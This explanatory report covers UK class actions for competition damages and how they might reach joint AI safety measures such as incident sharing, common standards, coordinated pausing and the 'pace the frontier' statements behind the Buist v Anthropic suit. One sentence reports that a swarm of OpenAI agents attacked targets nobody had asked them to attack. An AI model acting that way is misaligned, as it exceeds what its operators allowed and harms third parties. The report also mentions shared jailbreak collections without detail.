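# UK class actions for competition damages and joint safety agreements between AI developers

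## The UK's competition damages system and the joint AI safety measures it could reach

Collective proceedings are the UK's form of class action for breaches of competition law. One person or organisation claims damages for a group of people or businesses who lost money through the same breach, and a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), decides the claim. Since October 2015, the CAT has been able to include people who have not signed up to the claim.

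The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for many of the same customers. They also cooperate to reduce the risks of their technology by exchanging reports of security flaws and signing common safety commitments. Researchers have proposed that they also agree to pause development when a model proves dangerous. Some of these joint safety measures could leave customers with a later or weaker product. Customers who lost out as a result might have a claim for damages, whether or not the UK's public competition authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes action.

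### The right to claim

Chapter I of the *Competition Act 1998* prohibits agreements between businesses, and looser coordination known as concerted practices, that may affect trade in the UK and have the object or effect of restricting competition there. It covers agreements to limit production or technical development as well as agreements on price, though section 9 exempts agreements whose benefits meet four conditions.

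Under section 47A of the Act, consumers, business customers, rivals and anyone else who has suffered loss from a breach of the prohibition may bring a claim in the CAT. The claimant can ask for damages, a declaration that the defendants broke the law and, in England and Wales or Northern Ireland, an injunction ordering them to stop. In a dispute over AI safety, an injunction could matter as much as damages, because it might end a pause while the danger that prompted it remained.

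A follow-on claim relies on a decision by the CMA, or by the CAT on appeal from the CMA, that the defendants broke the law. In a standalone claim there is no such decision, so the claimant has to prove the breach. Parliament opened the CAT to standalone claims in the same 2015 reform that created opt-out proceedings. If the CMA takes no action against a joint safety measure, only a standalone claim is available. Claimants can no longer base a follow-on claim on a European Commission decision unless it predates Brexit, as the claimant law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in its response to the *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025).

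### From one claimant to a class

Section 47B lets the CAT combine two or more of these individual claims. A class representative starts the case and runs it for the class. The representative need not belong to the class or have lost anything, but the CAT must consider it just and reasonable for that person to act.

The case can continue only if the CAT makes a collective proceedings order (certification). The claims must raise the same, similar or related issues of fact or law and be suitable for collective treatment. The CAT and the higher courts have since set out these tests in more detail. The order describes the class and states whether the claim is opt-in or opt-out. An opt-in claim covers only class members who ask to join. An opt-out claim covers all class members domiciled in the UK except those who ask to leave, while members domiciled elsewhere must opt in. An opt-out claim over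 an AI service with customers around the world would therefore automatically include only UK-domiciled customers. The outcome normally binds everyone represented in the claim.

Parliament had tried a narrower system first. Under the 2003 version of section 47B, only a "specified body" could bring consumer claims, on behalf of at least two individuals, and consumers had to opt in. The Consumers' Association, the only body authorised to sue, brought the system's single case, against the retailer JJB Sports over the price of replica football shirts. The case settled, and according to Mishcon de Reya, only a very small proportion of the affected buyers claimed their share.

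Breaches of competition law often cost many people a small amount each, as the Department for Business and Trade explained in *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025), so suing alone makes no financial sense. Filling in a form to join a claim may not seem worth the trouble either. Sir Gerald Barling, president of the CAT from 2007 to 2013, recalls in Stephenson Harwood's *Realising the benefits of competitive markets* (2025) that the tribunal urged ministers in about 2012 to add an opt-out procedure, "more in hope than expectation", and that industry lobbied hard against it. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 nevertheless introduced the procedure, but only for competition claims, and the CAT remains the only UK court that can hear an opt-out class action. Ministers wanted the procedure to deter future breaches and compensate victims without forcing defendants to settle claims that lacked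 merit.

Opt-out claims also change the sums at stake, because the CAT may award aggregate damages, a single amount for the whole class set without calculating each member's loss. Suppose a joint delay cost five million UK subscribers £10 each. Hardly anyone would go to court over £10, but a class representative could claim £50 million. Defendants do not get unclaimed damages back after an opt-out judgment. The money goes to a charity, the Access to Justice Foundation, unless the CAT directs some or all of it towards the representative's costs. The CAT can award only compensation, not exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. By contrast, a successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case can usually recover three times the loss.

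### Joint safety measures, by how far they limit what rivals offer

For competition law, it is useful to sort joint safety measures by how much they restrict what each developer can offer its customers. Shared testing and incident reports restrict developers least, followed by common standards and then joint limits on access or release. A coordinated slowdown, an understanding that rivals will develop or release models later than each would alone, restricts them most.

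**Shared testing and incident reports.** In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. The exercise did not require either company to withhold anything. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead discusses it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a study of how American antitrust law treats such cooperation.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, have a standing agreement to share information. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, they signed it in March 2025 and it covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get round their safeguards; threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.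 In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum described the scope as narrow and restricted the exchange to member firms. A year later, in its *Progress Update*, it reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that it planned a trial with other frontier developers. It also said that its legal and technical arrangements ensured antitrust compliance. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

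The information competitors exchange matters more than what they call it. Felstead warns that competitors who learn each other's release dates or pricing plans may compete less hard, even without a formal agreement. A report that a rival's unreleased model has reached a dangerous capability is useful safety information, but it may also reveal how close that model is to launch.

Members have since used the Forum's system for a purpose closer to their commercial interests. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor extracts a model's outputs, against its terms of service, to gain ground on its maker. The report relied on unnamed sources and described joint detection, not a joint decision to refuse anyone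 service. Still, a company that lost access after being mistaken for a copier would have a more obvious grievance than a subscriber would have over a shared list of jailbreaks.

**Common standards.** A shared safety standard can restrict supply if rivals agree not to release a model that fails it. The most prominent recent commitment of this type is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration published by the French presidency. Governments and developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed it on 9 November 2026. The text, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their models,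 including during training.

The UK is on the Dutch government's list of nine signatory states but not on the list of six in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which was still open to new endorsements. Neither a signature nor a declaration of this kind legally binds a developer. The declaration sets no common pass mark and names no event that would require all the developers to stop, so each can still decide for itself what to release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. That weakness probably makes the Call easier to defend under competition law.

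A second set of commitments followed within a month. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development after two months of negotiation, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026).

**Joint limits on access or release** give customers less than the developers could supply. The nearest example is the joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and said they were both strengthening safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards might make the models less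 useful to a security firm that pays to test encryption with them.

However, the statement does not prove that the two companies had an agreement. They announced similar steps together and consulted the US government closely on disclosure, but neither said that its safeguards were conditional on the other's, and each had an obvious reason to act alone.

**A coordinated slowdown.** No developers have published an agreement to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026), and in September executives spoke publicly about one. The best guide to the terms such an agreement might contain is a proposal from 2023.

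### The Alaga and Schuett pausing scheme

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a system in which failed safety tests, and not a date in the calendar, would trigger a pause. As Felstead sets it out, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and publishes no related research.
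3. Other developers receive notice of the dangerous capability. They too pause work on similar models, stop deploying them and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, developers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Most of the legal difficulty comes from the third step. A developer that shelves its own failed model has made an ordinary product decision. Under the third step, a developer may have to hold back a model because a competitor's model failed, which makes its customers wait too. The pause also has no fixed end, which would make it harder to determine later how much of the customers' wait the agreement caused.

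Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what binds the developers. Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and respond only to public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with one another, hire a third party to run the tests, and agree to report failures and pause. In the mutual auditor version, each developer signs separately with the same auditor and agrees to pause when the auditor reports a failure in its own model or another developer's. In the fourth version, a law or regulation could require the pause.

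Felstead sees little antitrust concern in voluntary pausing, provided that each developer acts alone, and none in obeying a legal requirement. He sees considerable risk in the pausing agreement, which an American court might condemn as a restriction of output without examining its benefits. He thinks separate contracts with an auditor would not remove the problem, because one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. However, an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits. Felstead's analysis concerns American law, and UK law has its own tests, but a UK claimant would look for the same features that worry him.

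OpenAI has already made a public promise that somewhat resembles a pause. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and therefore an agreement.

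### The questions for a risk assessment

A single arrangement can contain several types of measure. The Paris Call, for instance, combines incident reports with common standards. It is therefore safer to assess each commitment separately than to classify the document as a whole. For each one, the questions come in this order:

1. Would anyone bring the claim and pay for it? Mishcon de Reya puts the cost of collective proceedings in the tens of millions of pounds.
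2. Is there an agreement or concerted practice between rivals, as opposed to similar decisions that each took alone, and does it take effect in the UK?
3. Does it restrict competition, either by its very nature (a restriction "by object") or through effects that the claimant can prove? If it does, can the developers show that its safety benefits satisfy the section 9 exemption?
4. Has the CMA said or done anything about the measure, and does its silence help either side?
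5. Would the CAT certify a class of consumers, and would it do so on an opt-out basis? In practice the CAT decides this before it tries the breach.
6. How much did those consumers lose, measured against the counterfactual, meaning what the developers would have released, when and at what price, if they had not agreed?
7. Do business customers or excluded rivals have losses that are larger or easier to prove?
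8. Which terms could the developers change to reduce the risk without giving up the safety benefit?

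## How opt-out claims have grown, what they have paid and who funds them

A class representative rarely has the money to fight a competition case, so a claim over a joint safety measure would need an outside investor who expected to profit from it. That investor would look at how earlier claims had fared. Dozens of collective claims have reached the CAT since 2015, many against large technology companies. Very few accused rival companies of an agreement that no regulator had condemned, as a claim about AI safety probably would.

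### Claims filed since 2015

Davis, Celiktemur and Rudran (2026), in the *2026 UK Competition Collective Actions Report*, counted 49 distinct claims between 2016 and 2025. They counted applications as one claim if the same representative filed them in the same year over the same conduct. All three are economists at the Brattle Group, a consultancy whose staff give expert evidence in such cases.

The table sorts their list by the main breach alleged. Abuse of dominance, which Chapter II of the Competition Act prohibits, is the misuse of market power, usually by one company acting alone. A claimant alleging it need not prove an agreement.

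| Year filed | Agreements | Abuse of dominance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 2022 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2023 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2024 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

One of the 2025 claims, against Amazon, alleges both breaches and appears under dominance. All five claims that year were against technology companies.

The regime was largely dormant until the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on certification in *Merricks v Mastercard*, according to *Regulatory outlook for collective actions in 2026 and beyond* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Pinsent Masons also cites a count of 17 claims for 2022, against nine in the table, which shows how much the total depends on whether related applications are counted separately. New claims fell sharply in 2025 on either count. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/2026* (2026) gives an official figure of eight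 new collective actions in the year to March 2026, a period that only partly overlaps with 2025.

In July 2026 the law firm RPC described in *CAT Collective Proceedings* a "fresh wave" of claims over road fuel, housebuilding, trucks and technology. These claims were prospective, and some may never reach the CAT.

The biggest claim so far, by advertisers against Google, is for £20.2 billion. Davis and colleagues found that dominance claims filed from 2023 to 2025 sought nearly £3 billion on average, while claims about agreements have averaged between £1 billion and £2 billion since 2021. A typical consumer claim covers 24 million people. All these figures are the class representatives' own estimates, and most defendants that have paid anything have paid far less than was claimed.

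### Agreements that no regulator has condemned

Most of the 17 claims about agreements rely at least partly on an infringement decision by the European Commission or a UK authority, but about six do not. Two of the six are successive attempts to sue Amazon and Apple over limits on who could sell Apple products on Amazon. The others concern Norwegian salmon producers, a cryptocurrency, Visa and Mastercard card fees, and the commissions that lenders paid to car dealers.

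Only the salmon and cryptocurrency claims accuse direct competitors of agreeing with one another, and neither has gone well for the claimants. The CAT refused to certify the salmon claim in the year to March 2026. In the cryptocurrency case, the class representative alleges that four exchanges agreed to stop trading a coin called Bitcoin SV. This is the closest match to AI developers jointly holding back a model, because the complaint is about rivals withdrawing a product, not fixing a price. According to Davis and colleagues, the CAT struck out about £9 billion of the roughly £10 billion claimed and let the rest proceed. The representative appealed and lost, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal.

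By February 2026 no standalone claim about an agreement had reached a trial judgment, so a funder considering a case against AI developers would have no successful example to draw on.

Even standalone claims usually draw on an official finding. In its response to the *Opt-out collective actions regime review*, Hausfeld, a claimant law firm, classed only eight of 34 live claims as follow-on but said most of the others drew on findings by regulators in the UK or abroad. The second Amazon and Apple claim, for instance, came after proceedings in Italy and Spain and during an investigation in Germany.

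The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, made a similar point in a submission that the trade magazine Litigation Funding summarised in *Collective response*. It said that very few claims were "entirely unheralded" and gave a train fares case, which the passengers lost, as a rare exception.

Hausfeld and the Bar Council had reason to stress this because they were defending the regime against the charge that it attracts weak cases, but the list of claims largely supports their point. An investigation by the European Commission or the US Department of Justice into a safety agreement would therefore probably make a UK claim much easier to finance, even if the CMA did nothing.

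### What claimants have recovered

| Case | Breach alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Merricks v Mastercard* | Agreement | Settled for £200 million |
| *McLaren v MOL* | Agreement | Settled for £92.75 million, including costs |
| *Le Patourel v BT* | Dominance | Claimant lost at trial, December 2024 |
| *Gutmann v First MTR* and related train-fare cases | Dominance | One operator settled; the others won at trial, October 2025 |
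| *Kent v Apple* | Dominance | Claimant won at trial, October 2025; up to £1.5 billion |
| *Coll v Google* | Dominance | Trial opened in October 2026 |

Walter Merricks sued Mastercard on behalf of about 44 million UK shoppers, arguing that shops had passed on the company's unlawful card fees in their prices. He originally claimed £14 billion and settled after eight years for 1.4% of that. Lord Justice Males (2026) called this "a tiny fraction of the sum claimed" in *Innsworth Capital v Competition Appeal Tribunal*.

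The funder, Innsworth, opposed the settlement and then asked for £179 million, or 89% of the money. The CAT allowed it £68 million, which covered the £45.5 million it had invested plus a profit of £22.5 million, according to Monckton Chambers' *Merricks’ success in collective settlement proceedings*. Innsworth challenged this in the High Court. It argued that its profit was less than 12% of the settlement, while a charity with no previous connection to the case could receive £30 million or more (Fountain Court Chambers, *Landmark litigation funding challenge given permission to proceed*, 2026). The court dismissed the challenge on 10 June 2026. *Innsworth ruling clarifies UK antitrust court control over claim funders’ returns* (Zekaria, 2026) reports that funders warned the judgment could undermine the regime.

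The CAT set aside £100 million for the shoppers, with a limit of £70 each. It heard evidence that about 5% of them, or 2.2 million people, might realistically claim. If that many did, each would get about £45.

*McLaren v MOL* recovered far more of what the class had lost. It was a follow-on claim, based on a European Commission decision that vehicle shipping lines had run a cartel. The class representative's expert put the total loss at between £86.1 million and £215.8 million. The defendants settled in stages, and the last two agreed to pay £54 million after the trial but before judgment. In September 2026 the CAT endorsed a plan to distribute £56 million to the consumers and businesses affected, according to Law360's *CAT Says £56M Cartel Distribution Plan Maximizes Take-Up*.

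Low take-up by class members is a recurring worry. The train operator Stagecoach settled its part of the fares litigation in 2024, but few people have yet received money from any opt-out claim. Many respondents to the government's 2025 review pointed out that only one distribution had taken place, according to Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions*. The Department for Business and Trade has since accepted that take-up needs to improve.

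*Le Patourel v BT*, about landline prices, was the first opt-out claim to go to trial. The class representative lost in December 2024, and his attempt to appeal failed (Simmons & Simmons, *Collective Proceedings in the CAT*, 2026).

In the train-fare trial, passengers complained that the operators had made it hard to buy "boundary fares", which extend a London Travelcard. The CAT assumed that the operators were dominant but found no abuse. It concluded that they had acted out of concerns such as fraud prevention, not to discourage sales for commercial gain. AI developers might take some comfort that the CAT accepted a protective reason for limiting what customers could buy, but the case concerned dominance, and the law on agreements has its own tests for such reasons.

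A proven cartel does not guarantee a payout either. In a claim about power cables for offshore wind farms, the CAT assumed that a cartel had raised cable prices by 26%. But it ruled in October 2025 that households had not paid for the increase through a government subsidy scheme, because ministers would have set the same subsidy anyway. The ruling removed a large part of the claim.

**Apple.** On 23 October 2025 the CAT made its first award of damages to a class, of about 36 million Apple device users, according to LexisNexis' *Competition Appeal Tribunal makes first collective proceedings damages award (Kent v Apple)*. The tribunal found that Apple had shut out competition on its devices and charged app developers excessive commission. It measured the loss by comparing Apple's actual commission with the rates it considered appropriate, which were 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for handling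 payments inside them. It decided that developers had passed half of the excess on to users, and added simple interest at 8%. The total could reach £1.5 billion, near the top of the range that the class representative, Rachael Kent, had estimated in 2021. In February 2026 Apple still intended to appeal.

The judgment shows that an opt-out claim can succeed against a technology company without a prior UK infringement decision. But Kent sued one company over terms it openly imposed, and the CAT could calculate the loss from an actual commission rate. A class suing AI developers over a pause would have to prove that an agreement existed and value a product that customers did not receive.

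The trial over Google's Play app store opened in early October 2026. The claimants accuse Google of abusing its dominance in the Android app market and want more than £1 billion, according to Law360's *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*. The CAT has taken 13 months on average to give judgment after a trial, so a decision may not come until late 2027 or 2028.

### How a funder decides whether to invest

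A litigation funder pays for the case in return for a payment if the case succeeds. Class representatives' budgets are often £20 million or more, according to responses to the government's review.

The funder must also plan for defeat, because the losing side normally has to pay much of the winner's costs. Class representatives cover that risk with after-the-event insurance, which pays the defendants' costs if the claim fails and can be expensive. According to Hausfeld's response to the *Opt-out collective actions regime review*, two defendants in litigation over a truck cartel each expected to spend well over £20 million, and there were suggestions that the claimants might need £60–65 million of cover. Another class representative needed £15 million of cover.

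The money is tied up for years. The average stage lengths that Davis and colleagues measured add up to a little over five years for a claim that goes to judgment, or about six if someone appeals against certification. The averages for the later stages come from only a handful of cases, but they suggest that a claim filed in early 2027 might not end until 2032.

A funder's returns on successful cases have to cover its losses on failed ones. Innsworth received about one and a half times what it had invested in *Merricks*. A funder that earned that multiple on every successful case would break even only if two out of three cases succeeded, before allowing for the long wait for its money.

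Suppose instead that a funder expects to succeed in one case out of three. To break even, an investment of £20 million would have to return £60 million on success. If the funder received 34% of the proceeds, as Innsworth did, the defendants would have to pay about £176 million. Defendants often settle for much less than the sum claimed, so the claim would have to be much larger.

This arithmetic is consistent with what respondents told the government. According to *Swifter, simpler, stricter*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, they said a claim now has to be worth about £500 million to attract a funder. The figure is a useful benchmark for AI developers, but it is a rough guide from people who work in the field, some of whom want funding to become easier.

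Most joint safety measures would lead to claims far below £500 million. A class of five million UK subscribers would reach that figure only if each of them lost £100. Sharing reports of jailbreaks could hardly cause losses that large. A coordinated slowdown might, if it lasted a year or more and affected business customers as well as consumers.

Funders also consider how likely the defendants are to settle. Settlements have most often come between certification and trial, when the parties disclose documents and exchange expert evidence. An AI developer might settle to avoid handing over internal records about unreleased models and their weaknesses. But a developer that believed a pause had prevented serious harm might refuse, because paying would discourage future pauses.

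Funding is also limited. Hausfeld says some funders cap how much they invest in this type of claim and wait for existing cases to finish before backing new ones. Davis and colleagues identified only three funders behind the claims filed in 2025 (Harbour, Burford and Asertis), all of which had funded earlier cases.

However, a claim does not always need a commercial funder. The Home Office is paying for a claim against Motorola that includes the department's own losses. A large company that had lost money because of an AI safety agreement might also pay for a case that commercial funders would refuse.

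### The PACCAR ruling and the fall in new claims

In 2023 the Supreme Court made funding harder to arrange. It ruled in the PACCAR case that agreements giving a funder a share of the damages are "damages-based agreements". Legal Futures' *Second time lucky as government agrees to reverse PACCAR* explained that such agreements are enforceable only if they meet regulations from 2013, and that the law does not allow them in opt-out claims.

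Funders rewrote their contracts so that their return depended on how much they had invested rather than how much the class won. The Court of Appeal upheld this approach in 2025. Visa and Apple lodged appeals with the Supreme Court that September, according to Pinsent Masons. The new formula works less well for smaller claims, because a fixed multiple of a £20 million budget could take up most of a modest award.

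Parliament has not reversed the ruling. A Conservative bill to do so lapsed when the 2024 election was called. The Labour government promised in December 2025 to legislate, but left the bill out of the King's Speech in May 2026, as the law firm Akin reported in *UK Government Omits PACCAR Fix From 2026 King’s Speech*. In September the justice minister Lord Lemos told the House of Lords that the government was still looking for "a new legislative vehicle", according to Rose (2026) in *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*. There was still no date for legislation when Hilborne (2026) published *Campaign for ‘no win, no fee’ ban points finger at funding too* on 17 November.

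The timing of the fall in new claims in 2025 does not fit well with PACCAR, which some research blamed for most of it. Claimants filed 11 claims in 2024, the year after the ruling and the busiest so far on the grouped count. Pinsent Masons said in late 2025 that no case appeared to have ended because of PACCAR. Funders had other bad news closer to the fall, with the defeat in *Le Patourel v BT* and the small settlement in *Merricks*, both in December 2024. Davis and colleagues report that funders were signalling a move away from the UK because past returns did not seem to justify the investment. If poor returns mattered more than PACCAR, the Apple award could revive interest even before Parliament acts, although an appeal by Apple could reverse that.

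### The dispute over the regime's value

Critics say that the regime invites speculative claims. Fair Civil Justice, a campaign group whose members include the British and US Chambers of Commerce, describes "predatory litigation" as a growing business and investment risk. In 2025 the government said that opt-out claims had led to hundreds of millions of pounds in legal fees, according to Legal Futures' *Far more spent on legal fees at CAT than expected, says government*. The original forecast put the cost of the whole reform to business at £31 million a year. In July 2026 the government described the bar for certification as "still low" and proposed to raise it, the Law Gazette reported. The CAT had granted about 85% of the certification applications it had decided by the end of 2025, not counting those that lost to a competing claim.

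Hausfeld defends opt-out claims as "the only realistic means" for consumers, small businesses and public bodies to enforce their rights. Averty, Clark and colleagues explained in *The Opt-out Collective Actions Regime Review* that the consumer organisation Which? supports the claims as a deterrent as well as a route to compensation. Lord Lemos told the House of Lords that third-party funding was often the only option for group and consumer claims.

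Both sides have money at stake, because Hausfeld earns fees from these cases and Fair Civil Justice speaks for companies that might have to defend them. The results so far partly support each side. Without Kent's claim, Apple's users would probably have had no award. But the claimants lost the train-fare and BT cases after years of expense, and very little money has reached class members.

A claim about AI safety would strengthen the arguments both for and against opt-out claims. If the CMA took no action, an opt-out claim might be the only way for subscribers to recover a small loss from an unlawful slowdown. But with no regulator's finding and a loss that is hard to measure, it would also resemble the cases that critics call speculative.

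Such a claim could affect developers' behaviour even if it failed. A developer that won would probably recover only part of its legal costs, after several years of disclosure and uncertainty. Lawyers might therefore advise developers against a useful safety agreement that the CAT would have found lawful. That risk is greatest for agreements that restrict a major product for a long time, because these are most likely to produce a claim large enough to attract a funder.

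## Establishing an agreement that takes effect in the UK

After securing funding, a claimant must prove that rival developers coordinated their conduct and did not simply reach the same view about safety. Four American subscribers tried to do this in September 2026, relying almost entirely on AI executives' public statements. Lawyers for a UK class would probably start from the same statements, so the American case is a useful test of how UK law would apply.

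### The September 2026 statements

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He wrote that developers had to slow the pace at which they improved their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He did not want training to stop. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

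1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that common standards and limits on pace would need industry-wide coordination, some forms of which would be legally difficult without government support. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

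Rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Constantin (2026) quotes both posts in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* and reports Altman's statement that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. According to Huamani, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also replied that he agreed.

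Two later remarks may matter more. On about 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Meanwhile, an exemption looked unlikely. President Trump called the premise of the slowdown a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

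None of the quoted replies includes a speed limit, a release date or a test that a model must pass. Altman's one concrete promise was to admit evaluators, which does not by itself delay customers' access to a model. His remark about not waiting for an exemption is also less damaging in context. He had just welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements and was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, and he did not say that OpenAI would slow down without an exemption.

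### Buist v Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paid subscribers across the United States. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American ban on anticompetitive agreements. They have asked for a jury trial, an injunction and damages of three times their loss. They say they lost out because a slowdown makes a subscription worth less.

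Stan gives the fullest account of the evidence. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

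The request for a waiver is central to the plaintiffs' case. They argue that Amodei would not have raised the need for one unless he understood his plan as coordination between competitors, and that OpenAI showed intent by going ahead without one. The first inference is fair, but asking for permission to talk does not show that the talks took place, and Amodei's essay presents coordination on pace as something still to be arranged. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is stronger evidence for the plaintiffs because it suggests that rivals were in private contact before the essay appeared.

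*Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began months before September. For this they rely on *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, the same month that AI workers appealed to the US government. Amodei's essay repeated the phrase and linked to the statement's website. The statement alone is weak evidence against the companies, because employees who sign a public appeal do not usually commit their employer to anything, and a request for government help is not a promise to competitors.

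A working group of the companies themselves would be much stronger evidence. The plaintiffs allege that one had existed since July, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The commentary's byline is ChatGPT-5.6, so anyone relying on this point should check it against the complaint.

Published accounts of the case cover only its filing and report no formal answer to the allegations. The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment on 19 September. American defendants normally have 21 days to respond after they are served with a claim, or 60 if they waive formal service, and courts often allow longer in class actions. Defendants usually respond first with a motion to dismiss. The court would then decide whether the facts alleged by the plaintiffs made an agreement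 plausible. Under American law, similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. No court has ruled that the September statements amounted to an agreement. Later steps in the case will appear on the docket (3:26-cv-10693).

Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, have since made the opposite complaint. In November they sued the same companies and Meta in a California state court over dangerous development, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The suit gives each developer its own reason to be more careful, which matters when a court has to decide why several slowed down at once.

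### What counts as coordination in UK law

When the CAT decides whether companies have made an agreement or engaged in a concerted practice, it generally follows principles that the European courts laid down before the end of 2020, although section 60A of the Competition Act lets it depart from them for specified reasons.

An agreement does not have to be signed or legally binding. In *Bayer* (2000), the EU's General Court looked for a "concurrence of wills", meaning that the parties must have expressed a joint intention to behave in a particular way on the market. A social media post could therefore form part of an agreement. It is harder to show what the parties jointly intended. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" could be a promise to slow SpaceXAI's work, or it could mean that he thought Amodei had made some good points.

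In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which companies knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition, without reaching a full agreement. A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that does not. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A claimant's lawyer would cite that phrase to argue that such coordination fits the *Dyestuffs* definition.

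The Court of Justice accepted in the *Sugar* cases (1975) that a business can still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or seem likely to do. But it may not contact them, directly or indirectly, in a way that aims to influence their conduct or reveals its own decisions. So OpenAI could lawfully copy Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators because it worried about looking careless by comparison. If the two companies had arranged privately that both would make the promise, there would be an agreement, although it would be about evaluators and not about speed.

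To prove a concerted practice, a claimant must show contact between the companies, later conduct on the market and a causal link between them. Under *Anic* and *Hüls* (1999), once a claimant has proved that competitors coordinated, the court presumes that those still active in the market took account of what they had learned, unless they prove otherwise. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between mobile phone operators could be enough.

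For AI developers, much therefore depends on what they discussed in the weeks that Lehane mentioned. If they compared methods for testing models, the presumption would help a claimant little, because using better tests is not a slowdown. If one developer told another that it would postpone a training run until the spring, the presumption would apply to a company that heard this and carried on competing. That company would need evidence, such as dated internal plans, that the information had not affected its own schedule.

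A claimant would also have to prove the case against each company separately. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but, as reported, not SpaceXAI. Musk's three words would be weak evidence that his company had joined a common plan, unless disclosure produced further evidence.

### Public signals and matching decisions

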